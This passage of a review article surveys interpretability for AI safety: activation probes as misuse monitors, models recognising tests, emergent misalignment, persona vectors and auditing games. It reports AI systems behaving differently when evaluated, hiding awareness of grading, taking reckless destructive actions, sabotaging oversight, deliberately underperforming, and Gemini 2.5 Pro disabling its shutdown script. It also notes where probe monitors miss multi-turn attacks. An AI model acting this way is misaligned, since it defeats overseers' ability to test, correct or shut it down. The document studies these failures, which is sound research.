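| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

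The selected probe is about as good as the language model overall, but worse at detecting attacks that develop over a conversation. Its false-positive rates of around 1% on ordinary prompts would also be too high for automatic refusals at Google's scale. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini. The cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini alone and made slightly fewer errors, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They say their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

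### Cost and accuracy against a language model monitor

A probe needs little computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries in the residual stream, a linear probe on every layer needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In Anthropic's system, adding the probe cut the compute used for monitoring to an eighth of what the previous two-stage system needed, which used a small language model to screen the traffic. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that monitoring now requires about 1% additional compute.

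The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors overlapped less between their probe and a language model than between two language models, which is why combining the probe with a language model helped. But the previous two-stage system refused slightly less traffic (0.036%) than the version with the probe. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in the previous system at a higher rate, five in 569,000 attempts, though there were too few to conclude that the version with the probe is more robust.

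The most detailed comparison comes from Reflection AI, where Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent probe on activations from the company's model Beam. The probe carries information forward from token to token, so its score can reflect earlier parts of a session. Its training data was about a million labelled passages, most of them from long sessions in which an agent used tools. Labelling passages instead of whole sessions trains the probe to stop signalling harm when the model refuses a harmful request. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, with each allowed to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions.

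| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected in agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Isolated harmful requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless security requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe found far more of the harmful passages in long sessions than Kimi K3 did, but it raised more false alarms on the other tests. At these rates, a million harmless coding sessions would produce about 5,600 false alarms from the probe and 300 from Kimi K3. This comparison somewhat favors Kimi K3, because it judged each session as a whole while the probe scored every token. On the long sessions, Kimi K3 was at some disadvantage because it had no special training for the task and made only one call per passage. A language model labeled the probe's training data using many calls per label, so the probe is unlikely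 to be more accurate than that slower procedure.

A probe that needs little computation can still slow a system down or require more hardware. When the probe shared the four processors that ran Beam, it reduced output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth processor to itself, output fell by only 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20%.

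For lies, the comparison depends on whether the model's written reasoning reveals what it believes. Cooney and colleagues found that a language model reading this reasoning detected lies better than every probe they tested, but they warn that this may change if models learn to control what they write. Probes don't depend on the written reasoning, but so far they detect trained lies much less well.

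### Models that recognise a test

Developers also read and alter activations to check whether they can trust their safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that such recognition explained some of the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes an evaluation that used 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as a chance for the model to delete evidence of its own misconduct before an inspection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test in more than 80% of the scenarios, and it misbehaved in none. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%.

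The researchers then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, by steering against each at every token. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". They obtained the other four by subtracting activations for contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. The table shows the results on three evaluations.

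| Evaluation | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, strongest effect of suppression | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the tempting scenarios, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often, but suppressing most of them led to misbehaviour in at most 5% of cases. Suppressing ten random features of the same size reduced mentions of tests by less and never caused misbehaviour, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the results. In one scenario, the model refused to delete files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed a direction for testing. This suggests that awareness of being tested can affect the model's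 behaviour even when the model doesn't express it.

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved in other ways. An earlier version from the same training run was more sensitive to suppression and sometimes misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic also noted that behaving better in tests need not involve strategic deception, since noticing a test could remind the model of its ethical principles.

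Other explanations are possible. The directions might represent good behaviour as well as awareness of tests, or suppressing them might have weakened the model's reasoning. Several of the features represented fiction or fakery rather than tests specifically, so suppressing them may have made the model treat the scenario as real. The researchers also chose the steering strengths to make the effects as visible as possible, so the 8–9% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in deployment.

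An analysis of 1,000 responses from the earlier version tested whether the directions matter without steering. Among responses that did not mention a test, four of the features weakly predicted which ones were misaligned, so these features explain little of the natural variation in behaviour.

### The 2026 system cards

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments on later models. According to the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026), suppression made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on other behaviour. Anthropic offers two possible explanations, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than in tests. Alternatively, reasoning about whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case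 this reasoning would also occur in real conditions. Mowshowitz says it should not be hard to test which explanation is right.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers the same experiment. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. This pattern is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the model becomes easier to misuse rather than that it hides goals of its own. But suppression may be incomplete, so a small effect does not prove that awareness has little influence.

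By June 2026, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model often recognises evaluations or reasons about being graded, and does not always say so. Anthropic also used interpretability tools to examine cases in which the model took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and concluded that the model was aware at the time that it was overstepping. According to Digital Applied (2026), an online guide to the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, activations indicated hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where a model could easily exploit the grader. This awareness reportedly affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

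Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests much more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have been modest so far, but Anthropic considers the trend worth watching. Readings of unspoken awareness, like readings of hidden beliefs, are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised.

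These audits are only one part of how Anthropic judges a model. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The evidence in those incidents came from models' behavior.

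## Detecting and preventing unwanted traits during training

An audit of a finished model can reveal an unwanted trait only after training has produced it. If traits correspond to directions in activation space, developers could monitor those directions during training and perhaps keep unwanted traits from forming. This would use the tools of representation engineering for one of the original aims of developmental interpretability. Researchers have mostly tried it on emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples.

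### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability. Some of the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with only 6% of the answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

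When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not cause it. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them, not only on the code.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then built "model organisms", smaller models that show the effect clearly, by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. One with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. They also produced the effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and with a rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of two vectors. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation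 without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the misalignment rate of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, from zero to 40.7%.

### A persona behind the behaviour

If fine-tuning a model on code changes its answers on unrelated topics, the model has probably learned something more general than the code it was trained on. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for this general change in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every area, while training on the correct ones did not.

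They found the relevant features in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions increased most after fine-tuning.
3. They steered the original model with each feature and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
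4. They read the texts on which these ten features were most active.

Wang and colleagues called the strongest feature the "toxic persona" because it was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features represented sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters during pretraining. In their account, strengthening a bad character lowers the loss by making the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, but it also makes the rest of that character's behaviour more likely.

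Later work supports this account but shows that one rising feature is not the whole mechanism. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering with single features. Its search of a million web documents for the source of these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that had become less active and found several that could re-align a misaligned model when restored.

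### Directions that exist before the bad data

On this account, the directions should already exist before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them at 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. They extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Since a model early in pretraining cannot follow instructions, they described a character who had the trait and let the model continue the story.

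Researchers could extract working directions for traits after 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have formed earlier, but the method only works on models that can already write coherent text. The effect of steering toward evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The early directions continued to change. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, although this is far higher than unrelated directions would have in a space with thousands of dimensions. Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. The researchers found broadly similar results in a second model, Apertus-8B.

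Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning uses such existing structure. Nadaf had the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded the differences in activations. In each of four subject areas, these differences defined a small subspace, and the four subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, removing its activity in this subspace at every step. The misalignment rate was zero, compared with 27.7% in ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same dimension.

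This is strong evidence that the subspace matters, but the intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may simply have removed the model's ability to play a bad character. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

The same study includes a rare direct test of whether a trait has the kind of loss geometry studied in singular learning theory. Nadaf measured how the loss grows along the persona directions and found an exponent of 2.001, so the loss is quadratic rather than nearly flat as in the earlier u⁴ example. The curvature was about seven times that of a matched random set of directions. In this model at least, flatness does not explain why misalignment is easy to shift and spreads easily.

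### A sudden change that others could not reproduce

Edward Turner and colleagues also reported a sudden change partway through fine-tuning, at which the adapter's vector turned sharply and the model became misaligned. If such a turn reliably came with misalignment, it would give developers a clear moment at which to stop. To find it, they compared each checkpoint with the ones five steps before and after:

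cos θ = (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)·(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ) / (‖vₜ₋₅ − vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₅ − vₜ‖)

Here vₜ is the vector at step t. A value of −1 means training is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed direction.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the dataset of risky financial advice. The model became misaligned and the measure spiked near step 200, but the spike did not match the change in behaviour, and it did not recur when they misaligned the model again later. The measure rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming better or worse. Their test is not decisive, because it covered one model and appears to compare a spike in a rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from a larger one, but it shows that a developer could not rely on this signal without further work.

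They also found a problem with evidence that misalignment is easy to reverse. At first, 40 examples of good financial advice restored the model, and further bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had restored GPT-4o with only 120 examples of secure code, a result worth checking for similar differences between the datasets.

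Even the control from the original insecure-code experiment can fail. When Nadaf fine-tuned the same Qwen model on code, the insecure versions gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational versions, which serve as the control, did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. Misalignment from training on bad advice has been much easier to reproduce than the original contrast between insecure and educational code.

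### Persona vectors, step by step

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their method starts from a written description of a trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to extract the vector:

1. The model answers questions that invite the trait, once with an instruction to show it and once with an instruction to avoid it.
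2. A second model discards answers that do not follow the instruction.
3. The researcher averages the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers and takes the difference of means between the two groups, which gives a vector v for each layer.

The main novelty is that the process is automatic. Researchers usually keep the layer where steering has the strongest effect, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

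Developers can predict a change in personality by measuring how far fine-tuning moves the model's activations along v. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) says that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between this movement and how strongly the model later showed the trait. They also proposed checking the training data before training by projecting it onto v. For example, suppose v is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), the model's own answers have an average activation of (2, 1), and the answers in the dataset average (3, 3). Their projections onto v are 2.0 and 4.2, so training on this data will probably push the model toward the trait.

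The vector can also prevent the change. In preventative steering, the researcher adds the vector to the activations with strength ε during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. In the example, fine-tuning would normally raise the reading from 2.0 to 4.2. If ε is 2.2, the vector supplies the whole difference, so the weights do not need to move along v, and the reading returns to 2.0 when the vector is removed. If ε is 4, the reading starts at 6.0, which is too high, so training pushes the weights in the opposite direction and the reading is 0.2 once the vector is removed. This example is simplified because it assumes that training changes the model only along v.

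Grant and colleagues found that real gradients behave somewhat like this. Ordinary training on "evil" answers pushed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations further along the evil vector, and preventative steering reversed the push. Removing this component of the gradient weakened the protection but did not eliminate it, so something else must also contribute.

They compared the method with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to be evil to the training prompts and removes it afterwards. The table shows how evil the model's answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

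| Training data | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil answers | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Strongly evil answers | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |

A random vector of the same length and a vector for sycophancy both gave almost no protection. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting differed most clearly in models that were already evil. When such a model was trained further on strongly evil answers, preventative steering left it 61 points lower than unprotected training did, while inoculation prompting made a difference of less than one point.

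The sign of the vector is critical because steering a model away from a bad trait during training makes it compensate by moving toward the trait. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which subtracting the vector during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They ran each condition only once, on a model with seven billion parameters.

### What the protection costs

The first reports emphasised that preventative steering preserves general ability. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts to 93%. Accuracy was 79% with enough preventative steering to keep hallucination at its original level, and 37% when they instead steered the model after training to reach the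 same level. Preventative steering hardly affected scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, either in this experiment or in training on harmless medical data. With the medical data, it also lowered sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero.

Losing 14 points out of 93 matters if the purpose of the training is to teach the facts. Grant and colleagues found a similar loss when they trained models on evil answers written entirely in capital letters. Without preventative steering, a model learned to write 99.4% of its letters as capitals, compared with 50.8% with steering. Stronger steering removed nearly all the evil but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

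*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method affects other safety behaviour. They trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised each trait to 89–100%. The table shows how much of each trait remained with the strongest preventative steering, and how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, succeeded after training on hallucinated answers.

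| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Harmful requests that succeeded, without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector thus did far more to restore refusals than to prevent hallucination. This side effect was welcome but unintended and unreliable. Steering against sycophancy in Llama slightly raised the share of HarmBench requests that succeeded, from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on another safety test fell. MMLU scores barely moved in any of these runs and so did not reveal these changes. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once. They also steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi had steered all of them, which may partly explain why the traits were so persistent here.

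The method also works only for traits that someone can name and extract. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports a direction that the standard procedure could not extract, although using a vector from a related fine-tuned model recovered it.

### Reward models that learn to prefer harm

Emergent misalignment could do more damage in a reward model, because developers use reward models to train other models. Patterning has reduced one mild fault of reward models, their preference for long answers. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, deliberately produced a much worse fault. They fine-tuned two leading open reward models, each with about eight billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions, with the harmful answer labelled as better. As a control, they used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound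 and the more polite one was labelled as better.

The table gives the results for the Llama-based model. The first row covers 799 pairs of answers from eight areas of advice, and the second uses the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment work.

| | Original | Politeness | Harmful medical | Harmful financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers harmful advice | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
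| Prefers harmful answers to open questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| RewardBench 2 score | 83.8 | – | 78.5 | 79.0 |

The reward models' preference for harm spread to seven areas of advice that were not in the training data, but only partly to more general questions. Chat models trained on the same pairs changed much less. Puri and Prakash did not test whether a chat model trained with one of these reward models would become misaligned, so the danger to later models is still an inference.

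They also looked at how the preference reversed. A reward model computes its score from the last activation h and a fixed vector w:

r = w·h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos α

An angle α below 90° gives a positive score. In the original model, the average angle was 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones. Fine-tuning first narrowed this gap, then moved the harmful answers until they were about one degree closer to w than the sound ones.

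The squeezing was well advanced after 10 of the 63 training steps, when the model still preferred sound advice in more than 90% of pairs. An early warning based on it would have flagged harmless training too, because the same squeezing occurred in the politeness control, which never reversed its preference. Detecting the change early also did not require looking inside the model, because the gap between the scores of sound and harmful answers had already shrunk from 37 points to about 9.

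### Would anyone have had a warning?

The best evidence for an early warning comes from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore detected smaller proportions of bad data than their behavioural test did. But they trained a separate model on each mixture and measured it after fine-tuning, so the result does not establish that the feature would rise before behaviour changed within a single training run.

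The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the same misalignment test, but it deceived and sabotaged oversight more often in a broader set of evaluations.

Nadaf tried to forecast misalignment from the first training step by calculating how far it would shift the model toward a bad answer on each of 75 groups of questions. The forecasts correlated at 0.77–0.80 with the shifts after further training. But they mostly reflected which questions were easy to shift, and the first step on harmless chat data pushed the model toward bad answers more than the first step on insecure code did. As with the squeezed angles in the reward models, the signal was real but did not distinguish harmful from ordinary training.

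In most of these experiments, reading the data would have been enough. If 5% of a dataset is bad, a random sample of 100 examples has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one bad one, though the reader still has to recognise it. If readers notice only one bad example in ten, as might happen with subtle security flaws or medical errors, the chance of finding one falls to 39%. Projecting the data onto persona vectors could help most in such cases. For instance, *Knowingly Wrong* notes that in Chen and colleagues' study, training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more evil, which few people would guess from reading the problems.

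Behavioural tests can also help forecast unwanted traits. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a persona on prompts like their training data and on unfamiliar ones. After a probit transformation, the two rates often lay close to a straight line, so a developer could estimate the rate on unfamiliar prompts from the rate on familiar ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell, and developers already record the loss. The model's activations on each question before fine-tuning also predicted 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. This could help developers choose which questions to ask, although it does not identify a bad dataset.

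Ordinary tests are weakest when misalignment appears only on certain prompts. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting the bad data, training on good data afterwards or using inoculation prompts could hide misalignment from general tests. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training examples. Developers could write prompts to test for this if they knew about those examples, but might otherwise miss it.

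An internal monitor would be most valuable in that situation, provided it worked without a list of known bad behaviours. Wang and colleagues made some progress on this by ranking features using only the fine-tuning data, with no misalignment test. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100, which might have made a person reading the list suspicious. But the researchers acknowledge that their case was easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

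To show that such a monitor gives advance warning, researchers would have to track both features and behaviour during the same training runs and compare the results with matched harmless runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still lists this kind of experiment as a next step.

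## Does safety require circuit-level explanations?

Researchers can use directions to detect that a model has become more likely to misbehave, but seldom to explain why. Some conclude that safety will eventually require an account of the mechanism. Others think such accounts are out of reach or unnecessary. Researchers in singular learning theory say instead that the field lacks a theory of how networks learn.

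### The case for necessity

The argument that safety needs circuits rests on four premises:

1. Good behaviour in tests does not show how a model will behave elsewhere.
2. Readings that only correlate with a trait can fail on new inputs.
3. An account of the mechanism would show why a model behaves well, and therefore when it might stop.
4. Researchers can produce such accounts for the most capable models in time to use them.

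Good evidence shows that tests and correlational readings can fail. Barez and colleagues note that red-teaming and training on human feedback are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in tempting scenarios until researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and the Apollo probe did little better than chance at detecting lies that models had learned in training. However, these failures do not show that safety requires circuit-level explanations.

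*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 post by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, argues for mechanistic explanations. It compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and a mechanistic account to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. It also argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, so developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

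A reader of the post also argued that if developers select or train models using a signal such as a probe, they reward models that evade it. Knowing the mechanism might let them correct the underlying problem instead.

Another reader objected that to answer almost any question about a model reliably, researchers must rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would change the answer. This requires an account of the whole network, which no person could hold in mind. The objection is strong if circuits are meant to guarantee safety, but weaker if they are one source of evidence. Gao and colleagues, for example, studied a single bracket circuit in a small model and predicted which inputs would fool it.

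The post argues that mechanistic understanding would make it much easier to distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. It does not claim that safety is impossible without circuit-level explanations, and it concedes that full understanding may be unattainable. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much assurance safety requires and which methods can provide it soon enough.

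### Can anyone compress the mechanism?

The best-known attack on the programme is Hendrycks and Hiscott's 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They were responding partly to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

Their main argument is about compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If a description that short captured what the model does, they reason, developers could have built a far smaller model. A shorter description would also leave out rare cases, where simple rules fail and many of the risks arise.

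The argument from compression is convincing against summarising a whole model but less so against explaining one behaviour. Most of a model's weights have little to do with how it closes a bracket, so three steps can describe that computation fairly well. But developers most want to support general claims, such as that a model will not deceive them in any situation. Rare cases are what make such claims difficult to support, and here the argument is strong.

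Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that researchers merely assume that networks reason in ways people can grasp. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. Even if they are right, the explanations in a frontier model might be too long for anyone to follow.

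The rest of the essay reviews the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset but not on another. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that performed one task, and those parts did worse after a slight change in the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommend spending less on the field.

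Saliency maps are not circuits, however, and the essay does not discuss the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published earlier that year. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes more progress. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple language task contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLPs. The circuits in weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The post acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained the newer models to have simple circuits, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised.

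Hendrycks, who helped write the original representation engineering paper, recommends that approach instead. He credits it with making models more honest, removing dangerous knowledge and improving resistance to attacks. These uses show that some control is possible without circuit-level explanations. But a fair comparison of track records would also include representation engineering's failures. Prompting worked better than every steering vector in AxBench, and steering often shifts a model's behavior the wrong way on individual inputs.

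### SAEs against linear probes

The essay's most recent evidence came from interpretability researchers themselves. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They had chosen a task on which they thought SAEs might have an advantage. They reasoned that a probe using only a few interpretable features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

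They trained the probes on Gemma 2 9B, using harmful and harmless requests. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and turned others into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous question contained. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, a probe could fit the data and do well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

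The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which the researchers removed before the comparison. Removing these probably helped the linear probes too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods could detect poor data about as well. It also found no way of combining SAEs with other probes that consistently beat combinations without SAEs.

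The comparison tests two ways of reading a concept rather than circuits themselves, but it matters for circuits because researchers often build them from SAE features. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. If so, the SAE could be working as intended while the linear probe combines many concepts. They cut back their SAE research because of this result and similar ones elsewhere, but still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour.

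### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It would instead pick problems that matter for safety, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

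The team gave several reasons for thinking that complete reverse-engineering is still far off:

- SAEs and similar tools leave substantial errors, which show no sign of disappearing.
- Networks compensate for damage, so ablations give misleading results.
- Models increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and calls to external tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained much more complicated.
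- Networks with simple circuits show no sign of becoming cheap enough to use at the frontier.

Its main example of success is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most effective intervention in that audit was a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, although researchers had spent years developing SAEs partly in the hope of finding better directions. The auditors had a very incomplete understanding of the model, so the example shows that partial understanding can be enough to expose a problem, though it is less clear that it could rule one out.

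In another investigation, the team did not need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

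Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has also said that the most ambitious version of the programme is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast. But the team does not ask others to stop such work, which it calls "one bet among several". It thinks an additional researcher would probably achieve more with the pragmatic approach.

### Auditing games

The proxy task closest to this dispute is the auditing game, in which researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and others try to discover it. In a 2025 game, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. SAEs were among the methods that worked. In another game that year, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify which were deliberately underperforming. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) cite both games in *AuditBench* but point out that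 human auditors are scarce and cannot replay a game once they know the answer.

They therefore replaced the people with an AI agent. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it, example conversations or invented documents about the model, with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was correct.

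| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many generated text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat and many generated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box methods, in which a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confession. On models with the stronger protection, these tools made the agent slightly worse.

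Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Steering toward honesty made models confess to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads. A better investigator might therefore learn more from the same tools.

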